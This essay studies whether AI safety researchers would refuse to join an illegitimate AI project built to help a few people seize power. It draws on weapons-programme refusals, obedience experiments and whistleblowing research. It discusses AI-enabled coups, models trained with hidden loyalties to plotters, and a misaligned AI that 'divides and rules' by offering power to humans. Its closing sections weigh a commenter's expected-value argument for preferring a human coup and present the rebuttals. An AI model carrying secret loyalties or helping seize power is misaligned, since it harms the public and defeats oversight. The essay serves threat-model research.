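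Twelve of the 70 signatories in Chicago (17%) were safety staff, with jobs in biology, medicine or the health section, which studied radiation and protected the workers. One of them, the physician J. J. Nickson, had also been one of the seven members of Franck's committee. Most of the signatories were physicists or chemists. These figures don't give an objection rate, because that would require the make-up of the whole laboratory.

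### What the safety staff at Los Alamos did

The worst danger anyone raised was that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions. In 1959 Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe later insisted that there had never been any chance of such a disaster.

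Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot gas would radiate away, using assumptions that deliberately favoured ignition. The losses were larger at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank to about 1.6 at temperatures far above anything the existing bombs could reach. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

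The physicists who worried most about this danger were also the ones who could calculate whether it was real. Once they concluded it wasn't, it no longer gave them a reason to leave, and Teller became the leading advocate of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. An objection based on danger can disappear when calculations show that the risk is small. They might have refused if the calculations had confirmed the danger, as Compton claimed he would have, but we can't tell from this episode how they would have treated a safe bomb with an illegitimate purpose.

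The health group at Los Alamos had the more ordinary job of keeping radiation doses down. Louis Hempelmann led it, and James Nolan, a physician, helped plan for the first test. Two physicists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, had calculated that radioactive dust could fall on people living downwind, but Hirschfelder recalled that few colleagues believed them at first. Nolan took a safety plan to General Groves in June 1945. Groves was worried about secrecy and reportedly asked Nolan whether he was some kind of newspaper propagandist. The doctors eventually got radiation monitors and troops who were ready to evacuate nearby towns.

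Nobody was evacuated, although monitors found high readings at a few places outside the test site. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the dust had been a very serious hazard over a wide strip of land and recommended a much emptier site for any future test. Neither officials nor the project's doctors told the affected communities about the hazard. *The Public Health Crisis Conceptual Model* says officials knew enough about radiation to set up a health division, and argues that they should at least have informed those communities once the bombings of Japan were public.

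None of these people is known to have resigned over the danger. They argued for precautions and got some, and the test went ahead. Their safety jobs let them do something useful about the danger without leaving, and probably made the project easier for everyone else to accept.

### Norbert Wiener's letter

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, refused on grounds much closer to illegitimacy. During the war he had written a report for the government on predicting the paths of moving targets. In late 1946 a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy. Wiener said no, and the Atlantic Monthly published his reply in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels".

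Norbert Wiener refused to help with guided missile research because he thought the missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would do nothing to protect civilians at home. He had concluded from the atomic bomb that scientists who do such work end up giving unlimited power to the people they trust least. He therefore planned not to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists.

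Wiener was also one of the first scientists to worry about machines that pursue the wrong goals. In a 1960 article in Science he warned that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot interfere with, we had better be sure that the purpose we give it is the one we really want. This is close to the modern worry about misalignment. He is therefore an early example of a safety-minded scientist who also refused to hand power to people he distrusted. He gave up little by refusing, though. He had a secure professorship, and he pointed out in the letter that the company was free to ask the government for the report.

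### The boycott of Star Wars money

In nearly all of these cases, the number of people who could have refused is unknown. The main exception is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the proposed shield against nuclear missiles that President Reagan announced in 1983 and critics nicknamed Star Wars. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began asking academics to sign a pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme. By May 1986 about 6,500 had signed, including, according to the organisers, 57% of the combined faculty of the 20 leading US physics departments.

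That is more than ten times the 5% of Google employees who signed the Project Maven letter. But a physics professor at a leading university could usually find money elsewhere and risked little by signing, whereas the Google employees were defying their employer. The percentage also excludes scientists at the government's weapons laboratories, whose jobs depended on the programme.

The signatories gave several kinds of reasons. They thought a shield reliable enough to protect the population was technically impossible, and that a partial one would speed up the arms race, endanger arms control treaties and make nuclear war more likely. They expected the military to classify university research. They also thought famous universities' participation would make the programme look respectable when its managers needed support in Congress. This last reason is about political power, but the signatories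 did not claim that the programme was unlawful. Reagan had announced it publicly, and Congress voted on its funding.

Reagan's officials replied that they already had far more proposals from university researchers than they could fund. Plenty of scientists were still willing to do the work even though most of the best departments boycotted it.

The most striking refusal came from David Parnas, a software engineer and reliability specialist who had advised the military for years and did not oppose weapons work. He resigned in June 1985 from a panel on the programme's computing. He had concluded that nobody could write trustworthy software for the shield, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear war, and he argued this in a series of short papers. A later panel thought the software feasible if the designers kept the parts of the system loosely connected. Parnas complained that some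 colleagues privately shared his doubts but took the money because it would pay for good research.

Parnas is the closest of these cases to an AI safety researcher who quits because a system cannot be made safe. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had a different objection. He gave up that post in October 1985 because Teller was exaggerating the progress of a laser weapon to senior officials and the laboratory's director would not let Woodruff send corrections. Woodruff, a weapons designer, was defending the government's ability to make an informed decision, which is close to objecting to illegitimacy.

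### Refusing a dictator

Refusal under a dictatorship is more relevant to a seizure of power, because the person giving the orders may already hold power illegitimately. The consequences for those who refuse are also much worse.

Hussain al-Shahristani was a nuclear chemist and an adviser to Iraq's atomic energy commission. By his account, he objected in 1979 when Saddam Hussein wanted to turn the commission's work towards weapons. Security police arrested him that December and tortured him. Saddam's half-brother later asked him to help build a bomb, and he refused. He spent about 11 years in Abu Ghraib prison, most of them in solitary confinement, until he escaped during the Gulf War in 1991. He had also spoken up about the regime's treatment of its opponents, so his arrest may have had more than one cause. He objected both to the weapon and to Saddam having it, and those motives probably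 can't be separated.

The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar protested against the arrest of his colleague al-Shahristani and was then detained for about 20 months. After his release he led Iraq's secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. He has attributed the programme to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, while other accounts stress the pressure he was under. Someone who takes a risk to object once may not do so again, especially if the state has shown how it punishes people who keep refusing.

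The letters in which Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading Soviet physicist, asked to leave Stalin's atomic bomb project contain no moral objection to the weapon, although he is often remembered as a man who refused to build it. In August 1945 Stalin put him on the committee in charge of the project, under Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief. That autumn Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria had no respect for scientists and compared him to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He also thought the Soviet Union should find its own cheaper route to a bomb instead of copying the American one. Stalin let him leave the project in December, and the following year dismissed him as head of his institute. Kapitsa worked in a makeshift laboratory at his country house until after Stalin's death.

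Judging by the letters, Kapitsa was refusing to work under an incompetent and bullying boss. He may also have had moral reasons that he could not safely write down, and he later turned down other military work. An illegitimate AI project might also lose staff because of a bad boss, and those who left would not necessarily be the ones who cared most about right and wrong.

### Andrei Sakharov

Andrei Sakharov shows how a worry about danger can become an objection to the people in power. He joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948 and believed for years that a balance of terror would keep the peace. After a successful test in 1955, he proposed a toast, hoping that the bombs would always explode over test sites and never over cities. The marshal in charge answered with a coarse joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should supply the weapons and let others decide how to use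 them.

In the late 1950s he estimated that fallout from the tests would claim about 10,000 victims for every megaton exploded. He assumed that even tiny doses of radiation cause some cancers and genetic damage, so a small risk spread over the whole world for thousands of years would add up to many deaths. By that reckoning, the tests up to 1957, which he put at roughly 50 megatons, would eventually harm half a million people whom nobody could ever identify.

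Sakharov then tried to stop particular tests. In 1961 he passed a note to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, advising against a new series, and Khrushchev told him in front of colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work, and in October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, which he had helped to design. In 1962 he telephoned ministers and Khrushchev to try to prevent a test that he thought duplicated another and would kill people for no military gain, but he failed. He later described his sense of powerlessness that day as a turning point in his life.

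The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which Sakharov had argued for, removed most of his original worry, but he became more of a dissident afterwards. In 1968 his essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom circulated illegally and appeared abroad, and the authorities barred him from secret work. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, and the government confined him to the city of Gorky from 1980 to 1986.

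Sakharov's case is the best support in the weapons cases for the idea that safety-minded people would turn against an illegitimate project. He learned who could overrule him, and on what grounds, by arguing about safety. But he took about ten years to go from his first fallout calculations to open dissent, and he built bigger bombs in the meantime. The organisers of a covert AI project might need much less time than that. Most of his colleagues, who could do the same calculations, did not follow him.

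### How far the cases carry over

Of the people named here, only Parnas and Sakharov clearly started from a concern about danger. Meitner, Born, Rasetti and Katz objected to the purpose of the work from the start, while Rotblat left when the purpose he had accepted disappeared. Distrust of the people in charge mattered most to Wiener, and very probably to al-Shahristani. The sample is biased towards famous people and those who wrote about themselves, so the proportions mean little. The cases do show that people with many kinds of expertise refused, and that most of these refusals had little to do with whether the weapon was safe.

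Most of these weapons programmes had a lawful government behind them, which is the largest difference from an illegitimate AI project. Staff at Los Alamos believed, with good reason, that an elected president had authorised their work in a war against regimes that were committing mass murder. Refusing meant disagreeing with a policy that most of their fellow citizens would have supported. Staff would have far less reason to support an AI project meant to put a few people in power, so the share who refused to take part in a coup, if they knew about it, would probably be larger than the tiny share who left the Manhattan Project.

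Many researchers might not know the purpose of the project they are working on. At Oak Ridge, thousands of workers helped to separate uranium without learning that it was for a bomb. Rotblat heard Groves's view of the Soviets by chance, over dinner. If he had been living in the single scientists' quarters, as he later did, he might have lacked one of his reasons for leaving. Organisers who hide a project's purpose could also easily say instead that a rival might get there first. That fear persuaded even Rotblat, who thought scientists should not work on such weapons.

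Safety work at Los Alamos also differed from AI safety research. A doctor there protected workers and neighbours from a device that did only what its designers built it to do. An AI safety researcher studies whether a system will obey anyone, and so has to think about whose instructions it should follow. That might make them quicker than a health physicist to notice when a system is meant to obey a handful of plotters. The researchers who calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere are a closer match, but they asked a single technical question, got a reassuring answer and carried on.

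## What distinguishes people who refuse from people who comply?

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project while nearly all his colleagues stayed, but it is hard to say why, because he differed from them in both character and circumstances. He felt unusually responsible for the bomb, but he also had better information about Germany and could leave more easily. Psychologists have tried to separate the effects of character and circumstances. If character and beliefs decide who refuses, the organisers of an illegitimate project should expect the same people to refuse wherever they work, but if circumstances decide, safety-minded people might refuse first at one company and last at another.

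### Milgram's experiments

Between August 1961 and May 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on obedience, most of them at Yale. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every mistake in a memory test, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. In the baseline version, the teacher could hear the learner cry out from the next room, and 25 of 40 teachers still continued to 450 volts.

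Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, each with only 20 or 40 people. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to the top voltage. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% obeyed, but the rate varied enormously between versions.

| What happened | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant read out the questions | 37 of 40 | 93% |
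| Two fellow teachers urged the participant to go on | 29 of 40 | 73% |
| Baseline | 25 of 40 | 63% |
| The experimenter left the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 | 23% |
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| The participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 | 3% |

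In one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, actors posing as fellow teachers refused to continue. Nine in ten participants then refused too, although Milgram had recruited them from the same general public as everyone else. In another version, participants only read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks, and almost all of them carried on. Many people on a large AI project would be in a similar position. Someone who cleans training data or maintains the servers for a system with a secret loyalty contributes to the result, but another person takes the step that is plainly wrong.

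The experiments give less support to the idea that people refuse orders from someone who has no right to give them. In one version, the experimenter left an accomplice posing as another participant in charge of choosing the shocks, and 11 of 20 people obeyed to the end. After allowing for other differences between the versions, Haslam and colleagues found that people were somewhat more likely to obey a fellow participant than a scientist, though they warn that this result may be unreliable. The clearest influence on obedience was whether anyone gave a definite order to increase the shocks. Still, taking over an experiment is a far milder case of illegitimate authority than taking over a government.

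Milgram's numbers also have well-known problems. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often departed from the published script to keep people going. Many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, so some of those who obeyed may have thought they were harming nobody.

Later experiments have still found high obedience. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, told 40 people to press ten switches in turn, up to 150 volts, and 36 pressed all ten. Milgram's switches went up to 450 volts, so the result doesn't show how many would have gone that far.

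Other psychologists accept that many people obeyed but question the usual explanation. In an essay described in PsyPost's *Human obedience*, Stephen Reicher and Alex Haslam (not the Haslam who pooled Milgram's results) argue that people who do terrible things are often enthusiastic rather than simply programmed to conform. If so, staff who believed in a project's leader would need little pressure to stay, while those who never did would be more likely to leave.

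### Personality and politics

A French team turned Milgram's experiment into a television game show and later tested the participants' personalities (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015, *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*). The host, a well-known weather presenter, told members of the public to give another player shocks of up to 460 volts. In the standard version, 81% obeyed to the end.

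About eight months later, the team contacted the participants for what looked like an unrelated opinion poll, and 66 people answered. Those who had given stronger shocks tended to score higher on conscientiousness (self-discipline and a sense of duty) and agreeableness (a readiness to get along with others and meet their expectations). The correlations were 0.34 and 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who described themselves as more left-wing tended to give weaker shocks, with a correlation of 0.32. Women who had joined strikes or demonstrations, or might do so, also tended to give weaker shocks, but men showed no such pattern.

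These relationships are modest, the sample was small, and taking part in the experiment may have changed how people described themselves. But Bègue and colleagues cite an estimate that Milgram's changes to the situation had effects of 0.30 to 0.40 on the same scale. Character may therefore matter nearly as much as the situation, although most accounts of Milgram's work stress only the situation.

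These results give mixed support to the claim that safety-minded people are the likeliest to refuse. A sense of duty is probably useful in safety work, but here it was associated with obedience. The alignment researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed put little weight on authority and were mostly progressive, which might make them quicker to refuse than the general public, though perhaps no quicker than other AI researchers, whose politics may be similar.

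The French experiment is also less encouraging about allies than Milgram's. In one version, a production assistant ran onstage at 120 volts and asked the host to stop the game because it was immoral. The host brushed the assistant aside and carried on, and 74% of the 19 participants still obeyed to the end. With so few participants, the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 88%, but even the low end is far above the 10% in Milgram's experiment. The most likely explanation is that Milgram's two dissenters had the same job as the participant and stopped doing it, while the assistant only complained and was overruled. If so, a colleague who writes a critical memo and then watches the project go ahead may do little to encourage others to refuse.

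### What people predict and what they do

Milgram's participants could only obey or stop. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) describes an experiment in Amsterdam in which participants could also report the person in charge. A stern experimenter asked each of 149 students for the names of some fellow students. He said that he and a colleague had recently deprived six people in Rome of all sight and sound, that all six had panicked, and that the researchers had refused to stop when two of them asked. He now wanted to repeat the study on students, and he asked the participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading the fellow students to take part, without mentioning the harmful effects. He also hinted at paid work in future.

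He then left the participant alone for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and some forms. Anyone who thought the study was unethical could report it anonymously to the university's research committee by filling in a form. Of the 149 students, 114 (77%) wrote the message, 21 (14%) refused and 14 (9%) reported the study.

Nine of the 14 people who reported the study had also written the message. An organiser who watched only for open refusal would have missed them and might have counted them among the loyal staff. Most of those who refused without reporting the study showed little further interest in the room and apparently never considered the forms.

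The researchers described the same situation to another 138 students and asked what they would do. Only 4% thought they would write the message, 32% said they would refuse, and 65% said they would report the study. They predicted that 19% of other students at their university would comply, but the actual share was about four times as high.

This experiment's personality findings differ from the French one's. The students who obeyed, refused and reported did not differ significantly on any of six personality traits, including honesty, agreeableness and conscientiousness, or in whether they generally put their own interests first or also cared about others'. But only 35 people refused or reported, and Bocchiaro and colleagues say that a sample of more than 250 and better-chosen measures might have revealed differences. They point to an older survey of how Americans reacted to the trial of William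 Calley, an army lieutenant, for the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam. It suggested that what people think they owe to authority affects how they respond to destructive orders. That belief is more relevant to whether someone refuses an illegitimate project than general honesty or kindness.

Obedience depends heavily on the task. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying Unjust Authority*, ordered people to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to another participant whenever he failed at a task. Only 30% followed every order. So the 77% in Amsterdam is not a general rate of compliance with wrongdoing.

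The gap between prediction and behaviour suggests that surveys of AI researchers, in which 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons, may overstate how many would do so. In Amsterdam, 96% predicted that they would refuse or report, but only 23% did. If AI researchers overestimated themselves by the same ratio, the 31% would fall to about 8%. There is no evidence that they overestimate themselves this much, and researchers who might lose a salary could answer more or less realistically than students imagining a laboratory.

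Concern about AI safety might go with a stated willingness to refuse illegitimate projects but not with actual refusal. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people, and found that the factors associated with intending to report wrongdoing differ from those associated with actually reporting it. A survey would still correctly show which group refuses more often if safety-minded researchers and their colleagues overstated their readiness to refuse by the same proportion, but the whistleblowing findings give some reason to doubt that they would.

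On the other hand, Oelrich (2021) complained in *Intention without action* that whistleblowing researchers had claimed for decades, without evidence, that what people say about hypothetical cases doesn't predict what they do. The Amsterdam experiment doesn't settle this, because the people who made the predictions were not the people who faced the experimenter. It shows that a group can badly misjudge itself, but not whether the members who predicted they would act most boldly would actually have done so.

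### Who reports corporate fraud

Real cases of corporate wrongdoing give better evidence about what people risk. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, journalists 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, 7%.

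Sherron Watkins is famous as the whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal instead. Their figures may understate what employees did, since staff may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists.

Employees had an advantage in detecting fraud because they came across the evidence in their normal work. Access to inside information raised someone's chance of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points, although this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the biggest cases.

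Money made a clear difference to whether employees exposed fraud. A US law against defrauding the government lets people who bring forward relevant information receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such rewards are more likely in health care, because the government pays for a large part of it in the US. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. Successful whistleblowers under this law received an average of $46.7 million. People who exposed an illegitimate AI project might get no such reward if the project had not defrauded the government.

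Whistleblowers stayed anonymous in 45% of the cases that employees exposed. Of those who gave their names, 82% said that their company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities. Many told reporters that they would not do it again. The researchers found no evidence that the legal protections for whistleblowers introduced after the Enron scandal had any effect.

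Auditors are the closest match to safety staff, because checking is their job. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who did not, which gave them a reason to keep quiet. But their share of fraud discoveries rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, when a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. This suggests that safety staff would report more illegitimate uses of a model if their duties clearly included doing so, whatever they believe about catastrophe.

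These percentages are shares of successful objectors. Nobody knows how many employees saw a fraud and said nothing, or how many frauds never came to light, so the figures don't measure how often people who discover wrongdoing report it.

A 2012 study by Miceli and colleagues, as summarised in the magazine The Psychologist, suggests that employees who think their organisation has done something wrong speak out more readily when they know what counts as sufficient evidence, when their co-workers don't dismiss their concerns, and when they think they have some leverage. Turner made a similar judgement about leverage at Google when he concentrated on Dean.

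### Officials under unprincipled leaders

The research closest to the claim about safety-minded people concerns civil servants. In *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) examined whether the officials who care most about the public interest are the ones who resist a bad government. They surveyed federal officials in Brazil between July and September 2017, under President Michel Temer. He had taken over after Congress removed the elected president, Dilma Rousseff, in a process many observers considered undemocratic. A month before the survey, he appeared on a recording that seemed to show bribery, and by September his approval was 3% in one poll.

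The survey targeted 26,616 officials, of whom 15% responded and 1,695 completed both of the most important sets of questions. One set measured public service motivation, a commitment to helping society through public institutions, with questions such as whether people would risk a personal loss to help society. The other asked how often officials would respond in various ways if managers insisted on a policy that the officials were convinced was against the public interest and could do serious harm.

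| Response | Would do it often or almost always |
|---|---|
| Try to persuade managers to stop the policy | 64% |
| Privately urge colleagues not to carry it out | 38% |
| Quit if they had to carry it out | 34% |
| Privately tell outside groups or the media about the harm | 30% |
| Privately disobey | 25% |
| Privately undermine it inside the agency | 24% |

Officials with more public service motivation were more willing to do all of these things. On a scale from 0 to 4, a one-point increase in motivation went with 0.7 points more protest to managers, 0.5 more readiness to quit and 0.2 more readiness to sabotage the policy (the four private responses in the table combined). The differences remained after the researchers allowed for rank, income, education and ministry. So commitment to a mission predicted at least a stated willingness to refuse, which supports the idea that safety-minded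 staff would object more than others.

One reason for caution is that someone who has just said they would sacrifice their own interests for society will probably want to sound consistent when asked about quitting a few questions later. It is also odd to ask how often a person would quit, because one can leave a job only once. Respondents knew from the question that the policy was harmful, so they didn't have to find that out themselves. Schuster and colleagues have made their data public, so others can check the analysis.

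The more serious problem is that public service motivation may not closely match concern about AI safety. An official who scores high on it cares about ethics, equal opportunity and the welfare of the poor. A researcher who fears that AI will kill everybody may care about all of these too, or may think almost anything is acceptable if it prevents extinction. The Brazilian results are therefore better evidence about employees who worry about AI ethics or civil liberties than about those who worry about catastrophe.

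Circumstances mattered in Brazil too. Officials who thought the government could easily dismiss them, or whose managers supervised them closely, were less willing to sabotage a policy but no less willing to protest or quit. Longer-serving officials, who were closer to retirement, were slightly more willing to leave. Schuster and colleagues discuss an American survey that found no clear effect of likely punishment on officials' willingness to resist. They suggest that Brazilian officials may fear losing their jobs more because they have fewer good alternatives in the private sector.

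People who were ready to quit were also more willing to resist from inside. Of those who said they would often quit, 79% would protest to managers, compared with 56% of the others. They were also almost four times as willing to sabotage the policy. If they left, the leaders would face less opposition from the remaining officials. Saunders described a similar loss of internal critics at OpenAI.

Others may neither leave nor speak up. In *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Taggart and Bedwell interviewed staff at four American public land agencies about policies they disliked. Their responses ranged from sabotage and neglect to continued hard work out of duty. If a project's safety staff stayed but stopped trying, it would lose much of their skill, and a list of departures would not show the loss.

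### Do safety staff differ from their colleagues in circumstances?

These studies suggest that refusal depends partly on whether people know what a project is for, have somewhere else to work, can afford to lose their job and have allies. Safety staff may differ from their colleagues on all four. None of the surveys of AI researchers or accounts of resignations discussed earlier compares the two groups on these factors, so there is only scattered evidence.

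Safety staff are most likely to have an advantage in knowing that something is wrong. Participants in almost every experiment above knew this because they could hear screams or the experimenter told them about the panic in Rome. Staff on a covert project would have to find out for themselves. Davidson pointed out that people who test models might find a hidden loyalty. But the engineers who trained the loyalty into the model would know first, and organisers could show the testers a different version.

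Safety researchers who left OpenAI and Google DeepMind found work at Anthropic and METR, so some of them had good alternatives. But Turner was unemployed when he wrote his account, and many people who were not safety staff also had good alternatives. Safety specialists may have fewer potential employers than engineers who can work on any software. A single national programme like the fictional Project Prometheus would remove many of the rival employers that objectors now move to.

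Under OpenAI's old exit terms, how much people could lose probably depended more on when they joined and how senior they were than on whether they worked on safety. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is evidence that some safety staff will accept a large financial loss. No published figures show how many people on other teams faced the same choice and stayed quiet.

Having allies may be the biggest difference between people who refuse and people who comply. Safety researchers often work in small teams whose members share the same fears, and some have organised together before, with some names appearing on both the Right to Warn letter and the 2025 court brief. They therefore have a better chance of seeing a colleague refuse first. But groups can also make refusal harder, as happened when OpenAI's staff rallied behind Altman in 2023.

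In Milgram's experiments, seeing two others refuse raised the refusal rate from 38% to 90%. If safety staff refused an illegitimate project more often than their colleagues by the same ratio, about 2.4 times, the reason could be their values or simply that they saw teammates refuse. The difference would matter to an organiser, who could remove the influence of teammates by spreading the safety team across the project, as OpenAI did for other reasons when it dissolved its Superalignment team, but would find it harder to change people's values.

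A survey could ask AI staff about their job offers, unsold equity and trusted colleagues as well as their views on AI risk. Researchers could then test whether worried people are more likely to refuse than unworried people with similar amounts to lose and similar support.

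## Can concern about AI safety lead people to join such a project?

Worry about AI can also give researchers a reason to join a project they distrust. A researcher who thinks misaligned AI is the greatest danger in the world may decide that the project will be safer with her in it, that a rival would be worse, or that rule by a few people would at least be better than rule by a machine. These arguments give researchers who worry less about AI little reason to join.

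### Influence from inside

A safety researcher might join such a project because she expects it to go ahead without her, with someone less careful in her place. She could then run tests that her replacement wouldn't think of, argue for delay and notice early when something goes wrong. By this argument, the people with the most safety skill have the strongest reason to join, because they are the hardest to replace.

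Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for much AI safety research, made this kind of bet on a lawful company. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, more than from the money. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021. She was one of the four directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and she lost her seat when the staff forced his return. The foundation's bet may have done good that outsiders can't see. But firing the chief executive was the board's strongest power, and the decision was reversed within a week. An illegitimate project would be unlikely to give a safety researcher a vote on whether to dismiss its leader.

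Insiders with less power have won precautions. William Saunders and his colleagues got OpenAI to promise not to release the most dangerous class of model, and the doctors at Los Alamos got radiation monitors, but neither group changed its project's purpose.

Making AI more reliable is nearly all gain at a careless but lawful company, whereas people planning to seize power would use the same work to get an AI they could trust with a coup. They would be less likely to attempt one with an obviously misaligned system, so a safety researcher who fixed the misalignment might remove their best reason to hold back. Her work would then reduce the chance that the AI seizes power but increase the chance that her employers do.

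Still, joining doesn't always mean helping. Most of the students who reported the unethical study in the Amsterdam experiment had first written the message the experimenter wanted. Someone inside a covert project can report it, which someone who turned down its vaguely worded job offer can't do. This is the strongest argument for working from inside an illegitimate project, but it only supports exposing the project, and it applies no more to safety-minded people than to anyone else.

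### Better us than them

OpenAI began with an argument about rivals. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made the email public, along with one that Ilya Sutskever sent in September 2017 for himself and Greg Brockman. Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid a dictatorship based on AGI, and that Musk feared Demis Hassabis might create one. The same fear led Sutskever and Brockman to object to the control Musk wanted over a new for-profit company, which they said would let him become a dictator if he chose.

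Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, quit at the end of 2020 over the company's direction. He and several former colleagues who had left for the same reason founded Anthropic in 2021. In a Harvard Journal of Law & Technology article, Fan and Nguyen trace the unusual corporate structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's later company xAI to concerns about AI safety. All three companies then competed to build the most capable models.

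Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It calls this a "calculated bet". The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted the passage to attack it, and thought the real risk was that the rich and powerful would monopolise the technology and leave everyone else with a restricted version.

The bet has had some good results. In 2026 Anthropic gave up government contracts to keep its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which a less scrupulous developer might not have done. But every company that acts on the premise that AI is coming regardless makes that premise truer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic partly over this kind of reasoning. It is also unclear when someone who accepts the argument should stop. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German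 bomb, and nearly all of them stayed after the fear had gone. To guard against this, Saunders advises deciding beforehand when to stop racing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him, applied the argument to governments in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of AGI project, with the leading researchers working in secure facilities. He wanted this because he thought AI companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and because a comfortable lead over China would give researchers time to work on alignment without rushing. He also argued that a chief executive with sole control of superintelligent AI might be able to overthrow the US government, while a public project would be subject to a chain of command, courts and a constitution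 that had lasted more than two centuries.

Aschenbrenner therefore wanted a government project partly to prevent an illegitimate private one. The project he described would be lawful, and a safety-minded researcher could join it in good conscience. But Forethought's fictional Project Prometheus starts the same way. Secrecy would make it harder for staff to see whether the courts and Congress were still in control, and if that control had been lost, staff would have few rival employers to go to.

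In a reply to a comment on Forethought's LessWrong post, Davidson guessed that merging AI development into one project would make a human takeover more likely and a takeover by misaligned AI less likely. He thought this tradeoff should make people worried about human takeover wary of opposing a single project, and people worried about AI takeover wary of pushing for one. Two researchers who agree about all of this could still make opposite decisions about joining, depending on which takeover they fear more.

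### Is a human dictator better than a rogue AI?

Forethought's post said that preventing AI-enabled coups would be worth the effort even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people were working on it. A commenter replied that, if the same figure were right, a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen to humanity, provided it prevented an AI takeover by ending the race that causes most of the risk. If an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, a human takeover would destroy only 10% of it.

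Suppose a future with no takeover is worth 100, one under human rule after a coup is worth 90, and one under a rogue AI is worth nothing. If the chance of an AI takeover is 25%, a future without a coup is worth 75 on average, and a successful coup raises that to 90. With these values, the coup looks better whenever the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%, and the commenter believed that most people who had thought a lot about AI risk would put it above that. If human rule destroyed half of the future's value, the chance would have to be above 50%.

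This is the strongest reason a safety-minded person could have for helping a coup, and someone who thinks AI is easy to control would find it absurd. Those who replied challenged its assumptions one at a time.

A coup might itself lead to an AI takeover, since the plotters would struggle to control their system. Davidson added that a misaligned AI might "divide and rule", gaining influence by offering power to greedy humans. If a coup attempt had a 30% chance of ending in an AI takeover, it would be worth only 63 on average (70% of 90), so it would make sense only if the chance of an AI takeover without it was above 37%.

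Another reply was that a successful coup would probably replace a future in which the AI was unlikely to seize power anyway. If an AI helps a plotter take over a country and then obediently hands over the power, its developers have probably done well at alignment. If the chance of the AI seizing power was really 5%, the plotter has replaced a future worth 95 with one worth 90.

A coup also might not end the race. Davidson expected countries to keep competing recklessly after a coup in one of them. He also thought that a world careless enough to allow a coup in the United States would probably have neglected basic alignment work. His debate opponent agreed that the argument failed if the international race was very close.

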